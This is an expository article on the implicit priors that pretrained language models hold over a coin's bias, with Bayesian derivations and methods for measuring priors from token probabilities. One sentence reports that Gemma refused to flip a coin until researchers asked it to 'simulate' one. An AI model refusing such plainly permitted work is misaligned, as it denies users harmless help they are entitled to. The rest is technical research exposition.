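# The implicit priors of pretrained language models over simple random processes, and how prompts shift them

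## What it means for a language model to have a prior over a coin's bias

A language model is a program that takes some text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. If the prompt is "I flipped a coin and it landed on", the model puts some probability on "heads", some on "tails" and a little on everything else. A Bayesian statistician would derive the probability of heads from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the coin's possible biases, held before seeing any flips. The model's implicit prior is the prior that would lead the statistician to make the same predictions as the model.

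A model gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The weights then stay fixed, but the predictions still depend on the prompt. If twenty flips, most of them tails, come before the sentence above, the probability of heads may well fall. Researchers call this kind of change in-context learning. The coin is about the simplest case, and it is useful because we can calculate the correct prediction after any run of flips from a stated prior.

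### The Beta prior, its mean and its strength

The usual prior for θ, the probability that a particular coin lands heads, is a Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1−θ)^(β−1), where the positive numbers α and β set its shape. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Beta(50, 50) has a narrow peak at θ = 0.5, which is a fair coin.

Statisticians like this family because it makes updating easy. A coin of bias θ produces a given run of n flips with k heads with probability θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity and rescales, and the product is again a Beta distribution, Beta(α + k, β + n − k). Averaging θ over it gives the probability that the next flip is heads, the posterior predictive:

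P(heads next) = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

Before the first flip, k and n are both zero, so the prediction is the prior mean, α/(α + β). After n flips, the prediction is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency k/n, with weights proportional to α + β and n, respectively. The sum α + β is the prior strength, measured in flips, so a prior of strength 10 has the same weight as ten observed flips.

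Two priors can have the same mean but different strengths. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both give heads a probability of 0.70 on the first flip. If the coin then lands tails ten times in a row, the probability of heads on the next flip falls to 7/20 = 0.35 under the weaker prior, Beta(7, 3), but only to 70/110 ≈ 0.64 under the stronger one.

| Prior | Strength | Standard deviation of θ | First flip | After 1 tail | After 10 tails | Tails in a row needed to reach 0.50 |
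|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 100 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 40 |

The probability a model assigns to heads on the first flip gives only the mean of its prior. Language models tend to favour heads on that flip, but this doesn't show whether it would take four tails or forty to cancel the preference.

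### Why training on prediction could leave a prior behind

We can expect a language model to learn something like a Beta distribution, though nobody writes one into it, because pretraining minimises the log loss. For each token of training text, the log loss is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the model gave to that token. A predictor lowers this loss by matching the frequencies in its data.

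Suppose each sequence in the data is made by drawing a new bias θ uniformly between 0 and 1, flipping a coin with that bias four times, and recording only the results. Out of a million sequences, about 250,000 start with three heads, because the average of θ³ is 1/4. About 200,000 are all heads, because the average of θ⁴ is 1/5. So about four in five of the sequences that start with three heads continue with a fourth. A predictor given only the three heads therefore minimizes its average loss by assigning another head a probability of 0.80. The formula gives the same value for Beta(1, 1), since (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.80. Assigning 0.50 instead would raise the average loss by 0.28 bits, and assigning 1.00, the observed frequency, would make the loss infinite the first time a tail followed.

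The same counting works for any Beta(α, β) distribution of biases. Among sequences that open with a given order of k heads and n − k tails, the fraction whose next flip is heads is exactly (α + k)/(α + β + n). If the biases came from Beta(7, 3), the best prediction for the probability of heads after three heads would be 10/13, or about 0.77. The predictor can get this fraction by counting sequences, without seeing any coin's bias or applying Bayes' rule. Coins that land heads often produce more of the sequences that open with heads, so the counts already include the Bayesian weighting.

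Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave this argument for any set of sources with prior probabilities attached. The mixture of the sources minimises expected log loss, and conditioning that mixture on the past gives the posterior predictive. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, state that any predictor's expected loss equals the Bayesian predictor's loss plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their forecasts, a measure of mismatch that is zero only where the two agree.

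Actual networks come close to this ideal on coins. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on coins whose bias was 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. Both training priors have a mean of 0.50, but their predictions diverge as heads accumulate. After ten heads in a row, the uniform prior gives a prediction of 11/12, or 0.92, while the two-point prior cannot exceed 0.80 because it includes no coin with a higher bias. On test coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, knowing that only those two values occur should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions. The transformer trained on the two-point prior saved 2.293 bits relative to the one trained on the uniform prior, which matches the expected saving to well within the sampling error of 0.015.

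The argument holds exactly only for unlimited data. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Universal Predictors* that on a finite training set, a model with enough capacity minimizes its loss by reproducing the training sequences in their observed proportions. A milder version of the problem arises when the sequences are new but come from only a few sources. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained transformers on draws from a fixed pool of urns containing twelve kinds of ball. With a small pool, the network's predictions implied a prior concentrated on the urns in the pool. With a large pool, the implied prior was closer to the smooth distribution from which the pool had been drawn. With a pool of 32 urns, the network first approached the smooth prior, then moved toward the pool as training continued. Even in controlled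 experiments, the prior a network learns depends on how varied its training data was and when training stopped.

### The argument of Xie and colleagues

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to a model of text that is closer to real documents than coin sequences are. It replaces the coin's bias with a latent concept, a hidden property that all the sentences of a document share. For instance, short biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. In the paper's model of pretraining, one draws a concept from a prior and then generates the whole document from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unseen states and emits a token at each. The concept determines the probabilities of the moves. To continue such a document well, a predictor has to infer which concept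 generated it.

Now take a prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The model's prediction averages over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the coin's posterior predictive with the concept in place of θ. Each additional example should concentrate p(concept | prompt) on the concept that links names to nationalities.

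The difficulty is that prompts make strange documents. A biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every seam between examples is an improbable event that adds noise to the inference. Most of the assumptions in the proof are there to bound that noise:

- The model fits the pretraining distribution exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts in pretraining, and the prior covers all of them.
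- The delimiter between examples, such as a line break, does not point strongly to any one concept.
- Each example opens in roughly the way that text opens after a delimiter in the pretraining documents.
- Under the prompt's concept every move between hidden states has a probability above zero, and some state can emit each token.

Under these assumptions, Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most likely output becomes the optimal one as the number of examples in the prompt grows, provided that the tokens within an example distinguish the true concept from every alternative by more than the transitions between examples can obscure it. They expressed both quantities using Kullback–Leibler divergences and bounds on the noise.

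The theorem concerns only the most likely output, so it does not distinguish a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99. The separation condition also fails because biases vary continuously, and coins with biases of 0.700 and 0.701 produce practically the same flips. For such cases Xie and colleagues prove a weaker result, a bound on the excess error that shrinks as each example gets longer, but a single flip is about as short as an example can be. Their argument supports the general view that a prompt selects among possibilities learned in pretraining, but it does not imply the formula (α + k)/(α + β + n).

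To test the theory, they built a small synthetic dataset, GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset), with 1,000 training documents and about 10 million tokens from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on this dataset and tested both on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and the longest prompts, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 12-layer one 81%, a 16-layer one 85% and the LSTM 96%. The two larger transformers differed in accuracy despite having the same loss on held-out pretraining text, so loss alone did not determine how well a network learned from its prompt.

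The ablations are more informative than the accuracies. When Xie and colleagues trained on a single concept, leaving nothing to infer, extra examples in the prompt brought no improvement. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, which included every pair of neighbouring tokens but no concept, and on prompts from concepts outside the original five. A Bayesian would expect the last failure, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. For the same reason, under the two-point coin prior, the predicted probability of heads cannot rise above 0.80 after any number of heads.

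In GINC, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. This need not be a mistake there, because the probability of a sequence under a hidden Markov model depends on its order. For a coin with a fixed bias, the probability of a sequence of flips depends only on the number of heads and tails.

### Sampled coins and written coins

In all of these experiments, the experimenters drew a source from a known distribution and then sampled from it. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, did this at a larger scale. They trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 150 billion tokens in which every sequence came from a freshly drawn artificial "language", with no natural text. The prior of that model's training data is a piece of code that anyone can read.

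Web text does not come from such a generator. In a post explaining the work of Xie and colleagues, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab hypothesize that a model may still learn to infer concepts from real documents, much as it does in GINC, by using the topic and format that sentences in a document share. They list as an open question which parts of the pretraining data contribute to this ability.

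The gap is wider for coins than for topics. People usually write about coin flips for some reason other than recording them. A sports reporter mentions the toss that decided who kicked off, a novelist has a character decide about a marriage by flipping a coin, or a textbook author needs an exercise on the binomial distribution. A run of ten heads gets into print because it is remarkable, while thousands of unremarkable runs go unreported. Often no coin was flipped at all, and the author made up the result. The knowledge a model gains from such text is "report-mediated rather than firsthand", to use a phrase from *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026).

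The log-loss argument still implies that a well-trained model approximates the mixture in its training data, but that mixture is now made up of documents. The probability the model assigns to "heads" after "it landed on" therefore estimates how often writers finish the sentence that way. If writers name heads more often than tails, the prior mean will lie above 0.50 even though real coins are very nearly fair. The prior's strength is harder to guess, because a prompt may resemble a textbook problem about an unknown bias, where updating should be fast, or a story about an ordinary coin, where there should be almost none.

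There may also be no prior over θ that fits. A person who invents a random-looking sequence may avoid long runs, which makes heads more likely after a tail. Seeing a tail never makes heads more likely when a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. Feder and Urbanke expect transformers to stop matching Bayesian prediction when pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, and written coin flips seem to be such data.

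### Order-independence and de Finetti's theorem

A set of predictions fits a prior over θ exactly when it is exchangeable, meaning that the probability it gives to any sequence of flips depends on the number of heads and tails and not on their order. The predictions from a uniform prior are exchangeable. For example, they give heads, heads, tails the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads the probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

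Any predictor that averages over coins of fixed bias is exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence with k heads in n flips, θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k), does not depend on the order of the flips. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that if a predictor is exchangeable over an endless sequence of flips, exactly one distribution over θ reproduces all of its predictions. Making order-independent predictions is therefore equivalent to having a prior over the coin's bias. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, accordingly describes exchangeable beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments.

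Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If flips were independent with a known θ, a hundred heads in a row would not change the prediction for the next flip. An exchangeable predictor can learn from those heads, and it learns more slowly when its prior is stronger. A predictor can fail to be exchangeable even if each prediction depends only on the counts so far. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the first flip and 0.50 on every later one. It then assigns 0.35 to heads-tails and 0.15 to tails-heads, whereas any prior over θ would give the two sequences equal probability. A predictor that expects alternation also fails. If it starts at 0.50 and always gives a change a probability of 0.60, heads-heads-tails has probability 0.12 and heads-tails-heads has 0.18.

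De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. If someone draws two slips without replacement from a hat that holds one "heads" and one "tails", the two orders are equally likely, but no mixture of coins behaves like that, since any coin that can land both ways sometimes gives the same result twice in a row. Lecture notes from McGill University, *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023), accordingly define infinite exchangeability as a condition on every finite stretch of an infinite sequence. A language model reads a limited amount of text, so a check on its predictions can only cover finite sequences. Researchers can permute the flips in a prompt and see whether the model's probabilities stay the same.

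### Behaving as if, and computing with

If a model's predictions about coin flips are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem applies to them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing the theorem, explains that an exchangeable probability measure treats the flips as if a stable chance process had generated them. The theorem doesn't describe what happens inside the model.

A program can behave as if it had a prior over a coin's bias without containing one. For example, one program might count heads and flips and return (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) as its probability that the next flip is heads. A second program might store a thousand evenly spaced values of θ, the coin's probability of heads, and give them equal weights. After each flip, it multiplies each weight by θ for heads or 1 − θ for tails, then returns the weighted average of θ. Their outputs are practically the same, and both programs behave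 as if they had a uniform prior, but only the second contains a distribution over θ and computes with it.

Trained networks could be of either kind, or of neither. Ortega and colleagues claim only that their networks behave as if they had a probabilistic model, and say that the networks do not carry out the Bayesian updates explicitly. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize a mechanism close to the two counters, in which one part of the transformer collects the relevant counts from the sequence and another learns a map from counts to forecasts. They warn that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

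Aswadi and colleagues had a transformer trained on coin flips extend a prompt many times and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. From an empty prompt, the shares spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as the uniform training prior requires. From a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, they followed Beta(6, 28), the correct posterior. The spread of the shares shows how broad the posterior is, whereas a single prediction is the same for a broad posterior and a narrow one with the same mean. This evidence still comes from the model's outputs, and Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the method transfers to language models trained on text. Evidence from a model's internal activations is rarer. They cite work by Shai and others, who trained transformers on hidden Markov sequences and used a linear probe to recover the Bayesian posterior over the hidden state from the activations.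 That shows that a network of this type can represent a posterior, at least on a synthetic task, but not that a model trained on web text represents one for coins.

A language model's implicit prior is a distribution over the coin's bias θ that someone infers from the model's predictions. Saying that a model has an implicit prior is weaker than saying that it represents one internally, because it can be true even if no part of the network represents such a distribution.

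## Reading the prior mean from next-token probabilities

The mean of a model's implicit prior equals the probability the model gives to heads on the first flip, so it can be read from a prompt that contains no flips. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured it this way in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using several small open-weight models for which the probability of every possible next token was available. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to one, and averaged the results over 50 phrasings of the sentence. Every model they tested favoured heads.

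### From tokens to outcomes

The researcher first fixes the set of possible outcomes, here the words "heads" and "tails". A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and builds rarer ones from pieces. Gupta and colleagues found that in some models "heads" is one token while "tails" takes two, "t" and "ails". The probability of the whole word is then a product:

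P(tails) = P("t" | prompt) × P("ails" | prompt, "t")

Suppose "tails" is split into two tokens, "t" and "ails", and a model gives 0.42 to "heads", 0.20 to "t" and 0.90 to "ails" after "t". The probability of "tails" is then 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. Using the probability of "t" alone would include the probability of every other word that starts with that token. Multiplying token probabilities also works for a die, where Gupta and colleagues used the numbers one to six as outcomes.

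### Renormalising over the outcomes

The two raw probabilities sum to only 0.60, because the sentence can continue in other ways. Gupta and colleagues divide each by the sum, which they call linear renormalisation:

0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70

This is the probability of heads given that one of the two words comes next. Its total variation distance from a fair coin is 0.20.

They warn against a different formula, which applies a softmax to the probabilities. A softmax exponentiates each number before dividing by the sum, and here it gives

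e^0.42 / (e^0.42 + e^0.18) = 1.522 / 2.719 = 0.56

Dividing top and bottom by e^0.42 gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.24), so the result depends only on the difference between the raw probabilities, whereas linear renormalisation depends on their ratio. When other continuations receive more probability, the ratio of heads to tails can stay the same while the difference shrinks, which moves the softmax result towards one half.

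| Raw heads | Raw tails | Left out | Linear | Softmax over probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.560 |
| 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.506 |
| 0.0042 | 0.0018 | 0.994 | 0.70 | 0.5006 |

This formula gives only e/(e + 1) = 0.73 even for a model certain of heads, with raw values of 1 and 0. On a badly chosen prompt, its result would suggest a nearly fair coin for almost any model.

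Gupta and colleagues attribute the formula to *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024), but that paper applies the softmax to the logits, the scores a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. Each token's probability is e^logit divided by a sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for both words and cancels, so a softmax over the two logits gives 0.70 again. For outcomes of one token each, the two papers use the same method. The drift comes only from exponentiating numbers that are already probabilities.

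### What the missing probability may hide

Renormalising discards the remaining 0.40. This does no harm if that probability belongs to continuations such as "the floor", since those sentences don't report a result. But some of it may belong to other ways of reporting a result, such as "Heads" with a capital letter, "the tails side", or an opening quotation mark before the word. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of one answer compete for probability, so the answer looks less likely than it is.

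The true figure for heads could be as low as 0.42, if all the missing probability belongs to other wordings of tails, or as high as 0.82, if it all belongs to other wordings of heads. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the ranking is safe when the missing probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. Here the gap is 0.24 and the missing probability is 0.40, so heads may not even be the more likely answer. Raw values of 0.63 and 0.27 also renormalise to 0.70, but they leave out only 0.10, so heads must lie between 0.63 and 0.73. The raw total is therefore worth reporting next to the renormalised figure.

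Gupta and colleagues checked that alternative completions had low probability in their experiments, and they concede that the method would mislead if a model gave them high probability. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) interpret a reading only if the admissible answers have a total probability of at least 0.3. The example meets this threshold, which shows that the threshold is lenient.

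Holtzman and colleagues propose reweighting each answer by how likely it is a priori in that kind of text. This correction makes sense for choosing the right answer to a question, but it would be a mistake here because the a priori likelihood of "heads" is the quantity the researcher wants.

### Averaging over phrasings

The wording of a single sentence may affect the result, so Gupta and colleagues wrote 50, including "The result of my coin flip is", "I tossed a coin, and it fell on" and "The coin came to rest on". None contains the word "heads" or "tails", so no phrasing can favour an outcome by naming it.

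The estimate depends slightly on whether renormalising comes before or after combining the phrasings. If another phrasing gives each outcome a raw probability of 0.05, or 0.50 after renormalising, the average of 0.70 and 0.50 is 0.60. Adding up the raw probabilities before renormalising gives 0.47/0.70 = 0.67, because the phrasing with more probability on the two words counts for more. Renormalising within each phrasing first gives them all equal weight.

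The average still depends on the list of sentences. All 50 are plain reports of a flip that has already happened, and a list of textbook exercises or betting stories might well produce a different mean. The phrasings are also not a random sample from any population, so the standard error of their average is a poor guide to what other wordings would give.

### Models trained to chat

The procedure so far suits a base model, which continues text. Instruction-tuned models take input formatted as a conversation, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. If the user asks for a coin flip, the reply may well open with "Sure" or "I", and the researcher then learns almost nothing about the coin from the first token.

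*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. The reply may begin with a full sentence instead of the answer, or with a token that only looks like an answer, as when "A possible answer could be C" starts with the letter of the wrong option. A single opening token can also have nearly all of the probability. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that, on school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995, while the base version spread its probability much more widely. If a token other than "heads" or "tails" had that probability, the two answers would share at most 0.005.

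The remedy is to write the start of the model's reply. Gupta and colleagues put a request in the user's turn and begin the reply with "I tossed a coin and it landed on". They also remove the marker that would close the reply, so the model has to continue the sentence and its next token is the result of the toss.

Where the unfinished sentence goes can matter a good deal. Li and colleagues put it at the end of the user's turn and at the start of the reply, and checked whether the probability of heads responded to flips given earlier in the prompt. The probability responded adequately in Llama-3.1-8B when the sentence was at the end of the user's turn, and in Qwen3-8B when it was at the start of the reply. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, it didn't respond adequately with either placement. A reading that doesn't change with evidence about the coin is hard to interpret as a belief about the coin's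 bias. Li and colleagues also asked the models to state an estimate, which need not agree with the probability of the next word.

### Lettered options

Another way to get the answer into one token is to offer a choice of letters. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) do this in *BayesBench*, a set of tests of how models update beliefs. They tell the model that it is predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias and should reply with one letter, A for heads or B for tails. They add up the probabilities of the upper-case and lower-case versions of each letter, which deals with one source of surface form competition.

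Letters bring a problem of their own, because a model may prefer A whatever it stands for. Samanta and colleagues therefore ask twice, swapping the meanings of the letters, and average the two probabilities for heads:

P(heads) = ½ × [P(A when A is heads) + P(B when B is heads)]

If the model assigns heads a probability of 0.75 when it is option A and 0.55 when it is option B, the estimate is the average, 0.65, and being option A raises the probability by 0.10 from that average. Swapping the options also changes which outcome the prompt names first, so averaging balances the effect of order too. With more options, each outcome appears in each position once, so five options need five queries instead of the 120 needed to cover every ordering.

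Samanta and colleagues prove that the average cancels the bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability of the option placed there. This assumption can't always hold, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose position A multiplies an option's odds by four, position B has no effect, and the underlying probability of heads is 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. The model would then give heads a probability of 0.97 as option A and 0.69 as option B, which average to 0.83. Averaging the log odds would recover 0.90. The simple average can therefore understate a model's strong preference for heads.

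When the letters A and B have a combined probability below 0.01, the code returns 0.5 and raises a flag. Anyone reusing the code should drop the flagged values, or these failed readings will be mistaken for a prior mean of 0.5.

### Sampled answers

Many companies sell access to a model without revealing its token probabilities. A researcher can still ask the same question in many separate conversations and count the answers. The share of each answer estimates its token probability only when the temperature, a sampling setting, is 1. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which sharpens the probabilities when T is below 1 and flattens them when T is above 1. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.70 would answer heads 70% of the time at temperature 1, 84% at 0.5 and 64% at 1.5. At temperature 0 it would always answer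 heads, as would a model that gives heads a probability of 0.51.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, used this method on chat models. They sent the prompt "Flip a fair coin" at least 100 times per model. At temperature 1, heads made up 81% of the answers from Qwen, 89% from GPT-4 and 90% from GPT-3.5. Gemma, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 never answered tails.

Their study also shows the problems sampling can cause. Gemma refused to flip a coin until the researchers asked it to "simulate" one. GPT-4 answered heads only 65% of the time at temperature 0, although strictly deterministic sampling would have given the same answer every time, so a company's temperature setting may not work quite as its name suggests. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for twenty flips at temperature 1, 78% of its replies contained too few results to use. They discarded those replies and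 asked again, which amounts to renormalising and raises the same question about what was left out. Gupta and colleagues found that sampling was often unreliable, so they preferred token probabilities.

In a more recent survey, *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten one-word tasks, including a coin flip, to identify the models by their answers. He ran each task in four languages, usually 30 times each at temperature 1. A third-party website displays some of his data by model. According to *GPT-5.4 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered heads 15 times out of 30 in English and 20 times out of 30 in Chinese. The companion pages *GPT-5.1 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026), *GPT-5.2 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) and *Claude Sonnet 5 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) list heads shares of 67%, 93% and 100% across their coin-flip prompts. So a lead for heads is still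 common but not universal. Thirty answers also give only a rough estimate, since 15 heads out of 30 is compatible with any true probability from about 0.31 to 0.69.

Bruckner switched off the models' reasoning. This matters because when a model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities at the answer depend on that reasoning, as Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds*. If half of a model's reasoning texts led to heads with probability 0.99 and the other half to tails with probability 0.99, the token probabilities after any one text would suggest near certainty, even though the model answers heads half of the time. Sampling complete replies averages over the reasoning and gives the right figure, but that figure describes the model together with its reasoning.

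### Why heads?

Gupta and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families. They plot the first-flip probabilities without listing the values, but they report that base models generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different rate.

One possible explanation is the later training that turns a base model into a chat model, which can concentrate its answers on a single favourite. In the web forum post *japancolorado's shortform*, japancolorado found this plausible and wondered whether early base models would produce fair flips. Gupta and colleagues found that their base models favoured heads too, which counts against later training as the full explanation, though it may still make the preference more extreme.

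The most natural explanation is how often writers finish sentences about coin flips with "heads" and how often with "tails", since pretraining trains a model to match those frequencies. People asked to invent a sequence of flips start with heads about 80% of the time, according to research that Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite, so the invented flips in books and web pages probably aren't balanced either. The overall frequency of "heads", which includes phrases like "heads of state", should matter much less, because the rest of the sentence shows that it is about a coin. Neither of the two coin-flip studies counted how often "landed on heads" and "landed on tails" occur in training data. Van Koevering and Kleinberg did search several large collections of text, but they looked for written sequences of H and T to explain why models alternate too much.

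Gupta and colleagues suggest that some models have no single token for "tails" because the word was too rare in their training data, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the split is a result of word frequency and not a separate cause of the bias, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces already accounts for it. Some evidence suggests that the bias can occur without a split. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that Llama 3 began 97.4% of its sequences with H, T, H, H, and its tokeniser has a single token for each of these letters when spaces separate them. However, their tokenisation experiments examined alternation, not the preference for heads.

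Of the candidate explanations, they directly tested only the fixed order of the phrase "heads or tails", and only within the prompt. They asked for 20 flips and named either heads or tails first. People start with heads 87% of the time when heads is named first and 67% when tails is. The models showed no such pattern. In four of the six, naming tails first made heads a more common opening, and for Qwen the share starting with heads rose from 47% to 91%. For GPT-3.5 that share fell from 76% to 50%. They ran this test at temperature 1.5, where many replies were unusable, so the individual figures should be treated with some caution. Still, the prompt's word order can't explain the lead for heads in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, because their 50 sentences name neither outcome. The order of the phrase in the training text could have an influence, but none of these studies tested that.

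The most likely explanation therefore seems to be how often each completion appears in text about coins, mainly because this follows from how the models learn. A fairly direct test would be to count completions in an open model's training data and compare the counts with the model's predictions.

### A mean without a spread

A first-flip probability of 0.70 for heads fits any prior with a mean of 0.70, including Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30). These priors can differ in what they predict after a first head. The probability of a second head stays at 0.70 if every coin lands heads exactly 70% of the time, but rises to 1.00 if 70% of coins have two heads and the rest have two tails. Because one next-flip probability doesn't determine a distribution over θ, Samanta and colleagues compare only means in their coin experiment.

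If the 50 phrasings give first-flip probabilities from 0.60 to 0.80, that range shows how sensitive the model is to wording, not the spread of its prior. A model could give exactly 0.70 for every phrasing and still have a very broad prior. Its predictions could also vary widely between phrasings but barely change in response to flips within any one of them. Estimating the prior's spread requires evidence beyond first-flip probabilities, such as the model's predictions after it has seen some flips.

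## Recovering the spread of the prior

The more spread out a prior over a coin's bias is, the more one flip changes the prediction for another. A researcher can measure this dependence from the probabilities of two flips, from long runs of flips that the model generates, or from a chain of the model's own estimates of a coin's bias. The third method produced the best-known result, a prior for GPT-4 under which most coins land nearly always heads or nearly always tails, but that result may well come from the method rather than the model.

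### Two flips

Take a model whose predictions fit some prior. A coin of bias θ lands heads twice with probability θ², so the model's probability of two heads, P(HH), is the average of θ² under the prior. The variance of θ is this average minus the square of the mean:

Var(θ) = P(HH) − P(H)²

P(HH) is the product of two readings, the probability of heads on the first flip and the probability of heads after one head. The formula holds for a prior of any shape, but turning the variance into a strength requires a shape. A Beta prior with mean m and strength s has variance m(1 − m)/(s + 1), and solving for s gives

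s = (P(H) − P(HH)) / (P(HH) − P(H)²)

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the first flip and 0.75 after one head. Then P(HH) is 0.525, the variance is 0.525 − 0.49 = 0.035, and the strength is (0.70 − 0.525)/0.035 = 5. The prior is Beta(3.5, 1.5), with a standard deviation of 0.19.

A third reading, the probability of heads after one tail, provides a limited check. Beta(3.5, 1.5) predicts 3.5/6 = 0.583, and a model that gives a very different figure does not have this prior. But the check only tests whether order matters. Heads-tails has probability 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175. If order doesn't matter, tails-heads has the same probability, so heads after a tail must have probability 0.175/0.30 = 0.583 whatever the shape of the prior.

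Suppose half of all coins had a bias of about 0.51 and the other half about 0.89. That prior has the same mean and variance as Beta(3.5, 1.5) and passes the same check. After two heads, both priors give a probability of about 0.79 that the next flip is heads. After thirty heads in a row, the Beta prior gives 0.96, while the two-point prior can't exceed 0.89. Longer runs reveal more of the prior's shape because P(HHH) is the average of θ³ over the prior, P(HHHH) is the average of θ⁴, and so on.

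The table keeps the first flip at 0.70 and varies the second reading.

| P(heads after a head) | Variance of θ | Strength | P(heads after a tail) if order doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.035 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 0.71 | 0.007 | 29 | 0.68 |
| 0.703 | 0.0021 | 99 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | −0.035 | none | 0.82 |

The method works well for weak priors and badly for strong ones. Strengths of 29 and 99 differ by only 0.007 in one reading, and slightly rewording the prompt could easily move the reading that far. Ten heads in a row would separate them better, since the predictions would then be 0.78 and 0.73.

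When averaging over phrasings, the researcher should calculate the variance for each phrasing separately and then average the variances. Averaging the probabilities first can make differences in wording look like spread in the prior. For example, a model whose predictions don't depend on earlier flips might give heads a probability of 0.60 under one phrasing and 0.80 under another. The average of P(H) is then 0.70 and the average of P(HH) is (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.50, which implies a variance of 0.01 and a strength of 20, although all of that variance comes from the wording.

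In the last row of the table, a head makes another head less likely. The implied variance is negative, so no prior over θ, Beta or otherwise, can produce these predictions. Some models behave this way. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for sequences of 20 flips and found a strong negative correlation between the seventh and eighth flips from GPT-4 and Gemma. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) reports too much alternation in sequences from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, a milder form in GPT-4, and no clear sign of it in ChatGPT.

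Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that for a Bayesian model, the covariance between any two future flips equals the variance of θ. A researcher who suspects that a model habitually alternates between heads and tails could therefore compare the first flip with the tenth instead of using neighbouring flips. If the covariance depends on the distance between the flips, no single prior fits all the pairs. Formal tests of coherence build on this idea.

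### Long runs of generated flips

In the second method, the model generates the flips. The researcher samples a flip from the model's probabilities at temperature 1, adds it to the prompt, and repeats this for a long run. The share of heads in the run is one draw from the prior, and a histogram of the shares from many runs shows the prior's shape. Aswadi and colleagues used this method to recover the priors of their small transformers trained on coin flips.

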